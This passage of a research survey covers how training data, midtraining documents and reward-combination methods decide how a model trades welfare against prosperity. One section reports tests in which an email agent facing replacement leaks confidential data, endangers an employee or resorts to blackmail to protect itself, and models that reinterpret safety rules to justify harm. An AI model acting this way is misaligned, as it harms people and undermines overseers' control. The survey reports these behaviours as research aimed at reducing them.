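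The effect in the opposite direction was smaller. With 2% of examples favouring the charter, the profit-taught GLM model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. Profit was still its most common choice in the full results, ahead of the charter at 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the change as a reversal. Most of the remaining answers were unreadable or named another crew. The GLM model was an exception, as every profit-taught version of Gemma 3 12B and 27B chose the charter in a clear majority of answers with the same 2%.

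The control models are more relevant to a developer who starts with an ordinary model. This table gives the share of conflict cases in which one control of each type chose the charter, then the share in which it chose profit. Where Baines and colleagues trained several controls of a type, the table shows the one trained on the most unrelated text.

| Control model | Agreement cases only | With 2% favouring the charter | With 2% favouring profit | All examples favouring the charter |
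|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% / 84% | 11% / 81% | 12% / 79% | 96% / 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% / 69% | 65% / 28% | 8% / 87% | 98% / 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% / 47% | 85% / 11% | 10% / 86% | 96% / 1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% | 5% / 92% | 98% / 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20% / 71% | 43% / 50% | 20% / 72% | 96% / 1% |

After 2% of the examples favoured the charter, all four 12B controls shifted to following it most of the time (65 to 73%). Gemma 4 26B moved only partway, and the 4B model barely changed. The 4B model could learn the charter, since it followed the charter 96% of the time when all the examples favoured it, but 164 examples among thousands weren't enough. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would need just a few clear examples, so all these models learned slowly by that standard.

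A developer training a model on welfare and prosperity may be able to change how it handles conflicts between them by adding a small number of carefully chosen examples. The risk is that a dataset meant to contain only cases where the goals agree will probably contain mistakes. A person labelling the data might notice that a scheme raises incomes, overlook that it reduces leisure, and mark it as good for both goals. If 2% of the labels were wrong in this way, and most of the mistakes favoured prosperity, they could determine how the model handles conflicts. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect an even balance when income is easier to measure than leisure.

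### The price of following the charter

A model that had captured both motives might follow the charter when its crew costs slightly more than the cheapest one, and choose the cheapest crew when the difference is large. Baines and colleagues tested this by setting the ratio between the two crews' prices to different values.

GLM models that were taught the charter and saw only examples where it agreed with profit kept following it as its crew became more expensive. So did models finetuned only on examples that favoured the charter. But when 2% of the examples favoured profit, the models chose the charter's crew much less often as its price rose.

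This may be a compromise between the motives. Or the models may have been seeking profit but adding up the quotes imperfectly. They would then make more mistakes when the totals were close, and some of those mistakes would favour the charter. Either way, nobody had decided how much extra the charter was worth, and the apparent trade-off between the two motives was a side effect of 164 examples.

### Training on both motives

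In one version of the experiment, 80% of the finetuning data were agreement cases, 10% were conflict cases that favoured the charter, and 10% were conflict cases that favoured profit. This is the closest Dispatch comes to finetuning on both goals, because the examples show that neither motive always takes priority.

Baines and colleagues tried this mixture on GLM-4.5-Air models already trained on 190 million tokens about the charter or about profit. The mixture removed most of the effect of that earlier training and weakened both motives.

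It isn't a fair test of the proposal, however, because no rule determined which motive should win in which case. Suppose that nothing in a conflict case indicates the preferred motive, and that the model gives the charter's crew a probability p and the cheapest crew the rest. With equal numbers of examples on each side, the average loss is:

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p is ½, so the training rewards a model for choosing at random, much as contradictory labels do in preference learning. A model that chose at random between welfare and prosperity would follow each goal in half of its decisions. But it would be just as likely to reject a cheap measure that saves many lives as an expensive one that saves very few.

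A fairer experiment would label every conflict case by a rule, such as assigning the charter's crew unless it costs more than 1.3 times as much as the cheapest crew. In the earlier example, if Kest's starting fee were 200, its total would be 565, or about 1.1 times Uvara's, so Kest would get the run. With a fee of 400, the ratio would be 1.5 and Uvara would get it. Researchers could then test whether the model switches crews at the right cost ratio in new cases. Given the earlier results with explicit utility functions, models could probably learn such a rule. But Baines and colleagues didn't try this, and the results of the 80/10/10 mixture are weak evidence about whether a consistent trade-off would survive training.

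### Parts of a goal that training never uses

The finetuning data can leave part of the charter unspecified even when every example favours the charter. Seven of the charter's rules can decide which crew gets a run, but only five did so in finetuning. The other two, the limit of three runs a week and the rule about deferrals, never made a difference.

In this part of the experiment, Baines and colleagues used only conflict cases that favoured the charter. Both the control models and the charter-taught models learned the five rules that the examples used. When one of the other two rules determined the right answer, the control version of GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly in 19% of cases, and the charter-taught version in 53%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. The charter documents had described all seven rules, so training on descriptions of a rule helped, but much less reliably than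 training on examples that used it. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents.

Welfare also has many parts. If a developer's examples often involve health but never leisure or loneliness, the model may learn to protect health and ignore the rest. It would appear to protect welfare in every test that resembled its training data.

### Rewards instead of example answers

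The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning also affected which motive the models adopted. Baines and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma 4 26B. They trained its base version on the documents and then added the resulting changes to Google's public assistant version.

After training to imitate examples where both goals gave the same answer, the charter-taught version followed the charter more often than the control did, by 20 or 34 percentage points depending on which of the paper's figures is used. After reinforcement learning on such cases, with no written reasoning before the answer, the gap was only 8 points. Both versions then favoured profit, although choosing a crew for either motive would have earned the same reward in training.

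Baines and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering. In this setup, the charter-taught version started with a moderate advantage in following the charter, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. Its reasoning often used the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but the model then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

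### Models that sound alike

Asking a model which goal it had learned would not have worked in Dispatch. Baines and colleagues compared two charter-taught GLM models. The one finetuned only on agreement cases followed the charter in 90% of conflict cases, while the one that had also seen the 2% favouring profit did so in 13%.

The models were almost indistinguishable in conversation. They did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the charter and recited similar numbers of its rules when asked how they would pick a crew. They also gave similar answers about other situations, such as whether to follow a fairness policy that entitles one supplier to the next order when another is cheaper. So a model could explain convincingly why health matters more than output and still recommend the polluting plant. The developer would have to give it decisions in which the goals conflict and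 see what it chooses.

### From crews to welfare and prosperity

Unlike welfare, the charter is a fairness rule. It spreads work among crews without considering how much any of them needs it, and it always gives a single answer when at least one crew qualifies. Welfare depends on how much each person gains or loses, and measures of it often include consumption, which overlaps with prosperity. Because of this overlap, combining welfare and prosperity may be easier for a model than combining a strict procedure with a price.

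The world of Dispatch is also fictional, which helped Baines and colleagues limit the influence of what the models had already learned. Real models are pretrained on a great deal of text about health, income and the choices between them. It is plausible that they have learned roughly how people make these trade-offs, and that finetuning on agreement cases would leave this knowledge in place. No experiment in Dispatch rules this out, though the reinforcement learning results give some reason to doubt that such finetuning preserves earlier tendencies. Even if it does, the trade-off would come from pretraining, and the developer would still need to test whether it was the intended one.

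Most of the percentages come from a single training run, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The main effects are much larger and appeared in several models, though not in the 4B model. Baines and colleagues used a short, simple training process, and they expect that leading AI companies have more effective methods.

The proposal may have one advantage over Dispatch, because answers about welfare and prosperity would normally give reasons, while the Dispatch answers usually consisted of a crew's name. A thousand answers that recommend clinics because they save lives contain more information about the intended goal than a thousand that say only "clinic". Baines and colleagues added short phrases to their examples with little effect, but these phrases were formulaic sign-offs, and a full explanation of each decision might work better.

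## Does explaining the goals to the model first make it learn the intended one?

When the finetuning examples fit both goals, a developer can try explaining what they are meant to teach before the model sees them. Developers usually do this by midtraining the model on documents about the intended values. If thousands of memos and articles describe an assistant that recommends clinics because they make people's lives better, the model may later treat an example about a clinic as an example of caring about welfare.

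The odds formula shows why explaining the goals first could work. Documents can change the odds between welfare and prosperity before finetuning starts, and agreement cases then leave those odds unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 3 to 1 for prosperity and the documents multiply the odds on welfare by 30. Finetuning then starts at 10 to 1 for welfare, and agreement cases keep it there. But two conflict cases answered in favour of prosperity, each dividing the odds on welfare by 9, would shift them to about 8 to 1 for prosperity. In Dispatch, a small share of contrary examples did override the documents.

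### How developers make the documents

Developers usually start with a short description of the intended values, often called a model spec or a constitution, and have language models turn it into thousands of documents. To do this for Dispatch, Baines and colleagues crossed 36 subject areas, such as incident investigation, with 68 kinds of document, such as manuals, newspaper articles and job descriptions. For each of the 2,448 combinations, a planning model proposed titles, audiences and summaries. They didn't show it either motive, so that the charter documents and the profit documents would cover the same topics.

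Other models then drafted the documents, criticised their own drafts and rewrote them. A judging model rejected documents that misstated the rule, made a mistake in a worked example or invented an extra reason for choosing a crew. This step and some automatic checks left 94,733 of the original 117,501 documents. Baines and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of general text for training.

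Developers could put the same information into question-and-answer chats instead of documents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's constitution recalled it better and made up less about it than models trained on the same content as chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models have already learned to pick up facts from documents during pretraining, while chats mostly teach them how to use what they know.

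### The same cheeses, different values

To test midtraining, Li and colleagues used finetuning chats in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, because they value American culture, or just because they like those cheeses.

Researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on pro-America values. They turned each spec into a set of documents and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on each set. Then they finetuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

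The copies developed different preferences about things other than cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues trained each version with four random seeds, so one lucky run can't explain the result.

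When models had the documents and general assistant training but no cheese chats, their values carried over less well to new subjects. The chats fit both values equally well, but they are evidence against a third possibility, that the model has neither value and the documents merely describe some other assistant. A model with neither value would have no particular reason to prefer cream cheese. So examples that fit both goals may strengthen a goal that documents have already singled out, even though they can't determine which of the two a model learns.

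This is encouraging for a developer who wants one particular goal, but less informative about two goals. Li and colleagues gave each model one explanation for its cheeses and measured the two values on different sets of questions. A choice between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one would make those values conflict, as the polluting plant does for welfare and prosperity.

### From conversations to an email agent

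Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it. The model then has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The documents explained how fear of termination can impair judgement, and why an AI that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each finetuning example was a single question and answer and involved no email, so the test was quite unlike the training.

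This table shows how often two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, behaved badly. The "remeasured" columns show Baines and colleagues' later measurements of the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Remeasured | Qwen3-32B | Remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Finetuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same finetuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

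The documents accounted for most of the change in Qwen2.5-32B, while finetuning accounted for most of it in Qwen3-32B. In the new measurements of Qwen3-32B, the documents removed only about three more percentage points.

The documents also reduced the number of finetuning examples the models needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B did about as well as it would have with 40 times as many examples and no documents. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without documents, as long as the examples included written reasoning. This suggests that documents help most when good examples are scarce. A developer who only has cases where the two goals agree has no good examples of conflicts, so documents might help more there. This test can't confirm that, because self-protection was something for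 the models to overcome rather than a second legitimate goal to weigh.

### Rules and reasons

Developers disagree about how much of a spec should be rules. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, it argued that thoroughly explaining its intentions and reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. A model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies. The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation, so a developer should write more rules to cover more cases.

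Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules. The second explained the values behind each rule, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The amounts of document training and finetuning were the same for all three.

Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with bare rules. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. For the Qwen2.5 models, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the Qwen3 models, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

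If the spec only told a model to promote prosperity, the model could easily misuse that instruction to argue for the polluting plant. This would be harder if the spec also explained that prosperity matters because it pays for clinics, safer work and time off.

A developer can also put reasons into the finetuning answers. Adding a formulaic sign-off had little effect in Dispatch, but full explanations had a much larger effect in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. They first finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined an opportunity to misbehave, in situations much like those in the tests. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. With the best set of answers, misalignment fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved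 well in both datasets, so the improvement came from something else in its answers.

In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The most important step in producing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

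These results suggest that explaining every recommendation in full would be an easy way to improve the original proposal. But when both goals support the same recommendation, an honest explanation usually mentions both. For example, it might say that a clinic saves lives and also cuts sick leave. A thousand such explanations would teach a model that both goals matter, but not how much of one to give up for the other.

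### How long the effect lasts

Documents had a much weaker effect in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that face a choice and behave well. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third copy none. All three then received reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

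The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In chat tests, whether the documents described good or bad AIs mostly made little difference, and the copies given either kind behaved at least as well as the copy without documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

One of the chat tests poses difficult trade-offs in twelve areas, including health and economics, and checks whether the answers show sustained concern for human wellbeing. The copy given documents about bad AIs did better on this test than the copy given documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, whichever behaviour they described. If that is right, documents about welfare and prosperity could make a model bring up both more often without affecting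 how it weighs them against each other.

However, these documents were about fictional AIs in particular situations, and OpenAI says it hadn't tried teaching a model its own spec. Kutasov and colleagues did teach a model a constitution, using documents about it and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning.

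The later training may explain part of the difference. After training on the documents, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI used unrelated training on mathematics and coding. The models and tests also differed, so this is only a guess.

*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) falls between these results. According to Baines and colleagues, it found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or handle a conflict after finetuning. This is discouraging for welfare and prosperity, because the documents are supposed to help when the goals conflict. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the gains in their OpenAI model persisted under adversarial pressure, but those gains came from reinforcement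 learning on realistic scenarios.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits by midtraining it on documents. They spent many weeks on attempts that damaged the model's abilities or had no useful effect. Finetuning on chats that displayed the traits improved behaviour in all of their tests. Better documents eventually improved it in most of them, often adding to the gains from finetuning.

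Their early models could list the traits before they reliably acted on them. Kutasov and colleagues saw a more hopeful pattern, with models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailing less. But they also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A model could likewise learn that an assistant values welfare without fully seeing itself as that assistant.

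Finetuning can also make a model less likely to follow the parts of a description that the finetuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about it. They then finetuned the models on examples that used four of the language's unusual rules and left out four others. As finetuning went on, models of every size followed the first four rules more often and the other four less often. Similarly, a model finetuned only on questions about health might get worse at protecting leisure.

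### Documents about compassion

In the midtraining experiment closest to welfare, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that treated animal welfare as a normal part of good decision-making. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and city planning, and another language model marks the answers.

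| Ordinary training afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared during the first 2,500 ordinary examples. The comparison also favoured the documents, because they contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers that the other copy trained on.

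The concern for animals extended to people, whom the documents never mentioned. On a short test of compassion towards humans, models trained on the animal documents scored better than models trained on documents about urban density, and they still did after ordinary training. This suggests that a model can learn a broad concern for welfare from documents about one part of it, at least in a small model and on a short test.

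Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents describing compassion as something AI assistants naturally develop worked better than documents promoting animal welfare without mentioning AI. A welfare model would therefore probably learn more from documents about the assistant itself than from general essays praising welfare.

These documents are a problem for a developer with two goals, though, because they consistently present concern for welfare as a way to get better results, including more efficiency and innovation. This implies that welfare and prosperity agree. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the two must trade off once nobody can improve one without harming the other, but argue that many real decisions are far from that point. Their model was slightly worse at analysing trade-offs openly than the one trained on questions and answers, though this could have other causes. Still,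 a model that has only seen documents in which concern for welfare improves results has no guidance for cases in which it reduces prosperity.

### Writing down a priority

None of these studies teaches a model two values with a priority between them and then tests whether it follows that priority. The Google DeepMind team came closest. Their best-performing description of the traits also explained how to trade the traits off and when not to follow them. The team suspects these explanations helped, but didn't test the description without them.

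A document about welfare and prosperity would have to define both, since the definition of welfare determines which decisions are conflicts. It would also need an exchange rate between them, or another rule for trading one against the other. The polluting plant gave up 4 points of welfare for 5 points of prosperity. That trade is worth making if a point of each is worth the same, but not if a point of welfare is worth 1.5 points of prosperity. A document that only explains why both goals matter, however well, is consistent with either conclusion.

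The cheese documents only had to teach a preference for more of something, such as affordability. An exchange rate might be harder to learn, because the model has to judge how much each option gains and loses, then change its answer at the right point. Worked cases on both sides of that point would probably help, as they did with the charter. One document could describe a plant that the assistant turns down, and another a slightly cleaner plant that it accepts.

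Prosperity would have to take priority in some of these cases. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, using examples that each looked reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" A collection in which welfare always takes priority could similarly teach a model to reject anything that harms health, including a road that would save far more lives than it endangers.

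The model may also learn a limit imperfectly if it is worded as a negation, such as "no gain in output justifies a serious risk to health." Baines and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models can have this problem with documents containing negations. It would be safer to add cases that show the assistant choosing the healthier option and explaining what it gave up.

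The finetuning examples would then have to follow the same priority. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. Similarly, a developer with a written priority could check each label against it and remove mislabeled conflict cases, which might otherwise undo what the model learned from the documents.

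The cheese experiment could be adapted to test this. Researchers could give one model documents in which a point of welfare is worth 1.5 points of prosperity, give another documents in which the two are worth the same, and finetune both on identical agreement cases. They could then offer both models a series of plants, each a little more profitable than the last, and record where each model starts granting permits. If the documents had taught the models how to weigh the two goals, the first model would require more profit than the second before granting a permit, and the same difference in weighting would appear when the models chose between ventilators.

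## How can two objectives be combined into one training signal?

A developer who knows how to weigh welfare against prosperity can build that trade-off into the training signal instead of describing it in documents. Suppose one reward model scores each answer for welfare and another scores it for prosperity. Training requires a single score for each answer, or a single preferred answer in each pair, so the developer has to combine the two scores.

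The method can change which answer wins. Suppose a model has to recommend one of three policies for a region with polluting plants. Policy A closes the plants, policy C lets them run without limits, and policy B keeps them open but requires expensive filters. Their invented scores are:

| Policy | Welfare | Prosperity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

### Weighted sums

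If welfare gets a share w of the total weight and prosperity gets the rest, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4 regardless of the weights. The better of A and C always scores at least 5, so B never wins. A small increase in w, from 0.49 to 0.51, switches the winner directly from C to A.

B belongs to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy can beat on one objective without scoring lower on the other. But maximizing a weighted sum can find only part of that front. On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so either A or C has a higher weighted sum than B whatever the weights. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the options that weighted sums can find the convex Pareto front.

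A model that recommended A and C at even odds would average (5, 5), which is better than B on both counts, so never recommending B doesn't have to lower the averages. But each answer would serve only one goal. If a hundred regions asked for advice, about fifty would get no prosperity and the others no welfare. That may be acceptable if the regions can compensate each other, but not if each has to live with its own policy. The weighted sum also doesn't favor an even mixture, since with equal weights a model that always recommended A would score just as high.

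### Products, minimums and diminishing returns

Other rules reward balance within each answer:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 |

The square roots give each objective diminishing returns. The first point on either objective adds 1 to the total, while the tenth adds only 0.16. The argument for this is that people usually gain most from something when they have little of it, which is also why Jones and Klenow used the logarithm of consumption. Diminishing returns also discourage a model from endlessly pursuing the easier objective, because each further gain adds less to the total, making the neglected objective a better target.

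The developer still has to decide how quickly the returns diminish. If each score is raised to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, A and C beat B again. Taking the square root of the welfare score also discounts the gains of well-off people a second time if the score already uses the logarithm of consumption.

The product has a different weakness because it depends on where the scales start. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing about the policies, but it gives A and C products of 200, which puts them ahead of B at 196. Negative scores are a worse problem, since a policy that scored −5 on both objectives would have a product of 25 and beat all three on the original scales. The minimum avoids that problem but ignores most improvements. It gives (4, 9) the same score as (4, 4), so a model would have no reason to take the extra prosperity even though welfare would stay the same.

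*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared adding rewards with multiplying them in small language models. One task rewarded models for answering science questions correctly and for using the required format. Multiplying gave a better overall score than adding for one model (44.4 against 41.4), but a much worse one for another (54.3 against 63.2). When the rewards were for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods gave almost identical results. The science task is a poor test of balance, though, because a correct answer in the right format gets full marks on both objectives, whereas none of the three policies does.

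### When raters have different goals in mind

Many developers have people's choices between pairs of answers but no scores. Suppose half the raters judge by welfare and half by prosperity, and the developer pools their choices. The welfare raters choose A over B, the prosperity raters choose B over A, and the other two pairs also split evenly. A reward model predicts an even split only when two answers have equal scores, so the best fit gives all three policies the same score. Training on that reward doesn't favor any of them.

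Even if B improved to (9, 9), close to the best policy by either standard, the welfare raters would still choose A over it, and the prosperity raters would still choose C. Their choices show which policy each rater prefers, but not by how much.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is the goal each rater had in mind. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way, on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another answer.

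The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates get points for their position in each voter's ranking. With three policies, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Welfare raters rank the policies A, B, C, and prosperity raters rank them C, B, A. With equal numbers of each type of rater, every policy averages 1 point. If 60% of the raters judge by welfare, A averages 1.2 points, B 1.0 and C 0.8. B averages 1 point whatever the mix of raters, so it can tie with the others but never win.

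However, adding a worse policy can make B win. Suppose the developer includes policy D, which scores (3, 3). Every rater prefers B to D, while A and C each beat D only half the time. B now has the highest Borda count, so the reward model would favour it. Whether the model learns to recommend an extreme or a compromise can therefore depend on which bad answers are in the data.

The raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If 51% of them judge by welfare and everyone answers honestly, A beats B and C. The prosperity raters prefer B to A, so they could make B win by claiming to prefer B to C.

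Borda counts also give little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant would benefit greatly. Mentioning the grant does more good than harm on average, but it gets a lower Borda count than leaving it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefits from such comparisons alone. Ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average benefit if the hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every answer. That condition fails here because switching from welfare to prosperity makes A much worse and C much better.

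Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this effect in practice by training reward models on a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then checked whether each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
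|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model judged helpfulness fairly well, but it preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. The researchers reduced this by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, then judging answers by the low end of the range. Like taking the minimum, using the low end penalises an answer that does badly by one standard, even if it does very well by the other. The best version preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of the jailbreaks and agreed with raters on helpfulness 66.2% of the time.

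The method is useful when nobody knows which standard each rater used. A developer working on welfare and prosperity could avoid this problem by asking each rater about one goal and recording which one. The developer could then train a separate reward model on each set of choices, but would still have to decide how to combine the models' scores.

### Scaling the rewards in reinforcement learning

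In reinforcement learning, the way a method scales the combined reward matters too. A popular method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model write a group of answers to the same question. It then turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. When there are several objectives, developers usually add up the rewards before this step.

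*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that normalizing the summed rewards loses information. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for each of two objectives it meets, and the model writes two answers. If one meets neither objective and the other meets one, their totals are 0 and 1 and their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer meets both objectives, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, so meeting both objectives earns no larger an advantage than meeting one.

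The same division can magnify small errors. Suppose the group contains only A and C, and a measurement error gives C 10.1 points for prosperity. The totals are 10 and 10.1, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Training would favour C as strongly as if the totals had been 0 and 20. The risk is higher when objectives conflict, because a high score on one offsets a low score on the other and the totals end up close together. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem and a simpler one, in which the objective with the largest scale dominates the sum.

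Liu, Dong and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each objective's rewards separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. Compared with an answer that meets neither objective, an answer that meets both gets an advantage of +1.41 before the rescaling, and an answer that meets one gets +0.71. In the group with the measurement error, the advantages cancel out.

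GDPO still favors the extremes, A and C, over B because it adds the objectives together. In a group containing all three policies, GRPO gives A and C an advantage of 0.58 each and gives B −1.15. With GDPO, these figures are 0.13 and −0.26 before rescaling, so the push away from B is weaker.

Normalising each objective also changes how much prosperity a point of welfare is worth from one question to the next. Suppose the model writes two answers, one scoring 4.1 for welfare and 0 for prosperity, the other 4 and 10. GDPO treats the 0.1 gap in welfare as equal to the 10-point gap in prosperity, so both answers get an advantage of zero. On another question, a 5-point gap in welfare might cancel a 5-point gap in prosperity. Liang and colleagues describe GDPO as implicit reward weighting because it still merges the objectives before updating the model. A developer who wants a point of welfare to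 be worth 1.5 points of prosperity on every question would need to fix the scales in advance.

### How well GDPO works

In tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a tool-use benchmark, a small Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy after training with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, over five runs. It also used the required format more often after GDPO (80.7% against 76.3%).

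In mathematics, the models received one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These objectives conflict because longer reasoning often helps. Before either kind of training, a small DeepSeek model was right 29.8% of the time on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but exceeded the length limit in 91.5% of its answers. GDPO reduced that to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%, while accuracy after GRPO was 23.1%. GRPO did slightly better than GDPO in a few comparisons with larger models.

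GDPO's advantage over GRPO is less impressive in later results for helpfulness and harmlessness, a closer match for welfare and prosperity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *GD²PO* that one model's average score was 5.60 with GDPO and 5.43 with GRPO, but another model scored almost the same with both (5.76). Liang and colleagues also found hardly any difference between the methods on this pair of objectives.

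Liu, Liu and colleagues think GDPO wastes training on answers that are good for one objective and bad for the other, because the two advantages cancel out. The stricter version of their method drops any answer that is above average on one objective and below average on the other. Dropping these answers raised the two models' averages to 5.70 and 5.81.

Of the three policies, this filter would drop A and C and keep B. B is slightly below average on both objectives (4 against an average of 4.67), so training would make it less likely. The filter may be a good way to improve on both objectives where possible. But it removes the answers on which the objectives disagree, so most of the remaining answers resemble cases where the two agree.

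### Weights and thresholds

Explicit weights may not have the effect a developer intends. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to prioritize correctness over length by reducing the weight on length. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to length being the easier objective. In their training runs, models reached near-perfect scores on length early, while their accuracy dropped. If prosperity is easier to improve than welfare, a model could similarly concentrate on prosperity at first, even with a higher weight on welfare.

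A threshold that let only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. With it, a larger DeepSeek model trained with GDPO improved from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME, while the share of its answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who cared more about correctness would expect this tradeoff. Changes to the weight also had more predictable effects with the threshold.

A developer could likewise count prosperity only when a policy scores at least 3 for welfare. C would then score 0, but A's total of 10 would still beat B's 8. If each objective counted only when the other scored at least 3, A and C would both score 0 and B would rank first.

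Thresholds are also well suited to a rule that no gain in output justifies a serious risk to health. A sum can enforce such a rule only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds any possible gain. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI agents for caregiving, points out that GDPO doesn't guarantee that such a rule will be enforced. An agent that scored 8 on its main task but violated a safety rule could get a higher advantage than a safe agent that scored 5.

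### Training separate models and merging them

Another approach is to combine the goals after training. A developer can make two copies of the same model, train one for welfare and the other for prosperity, and average their parameters, the numbers that determine how each model behaves:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

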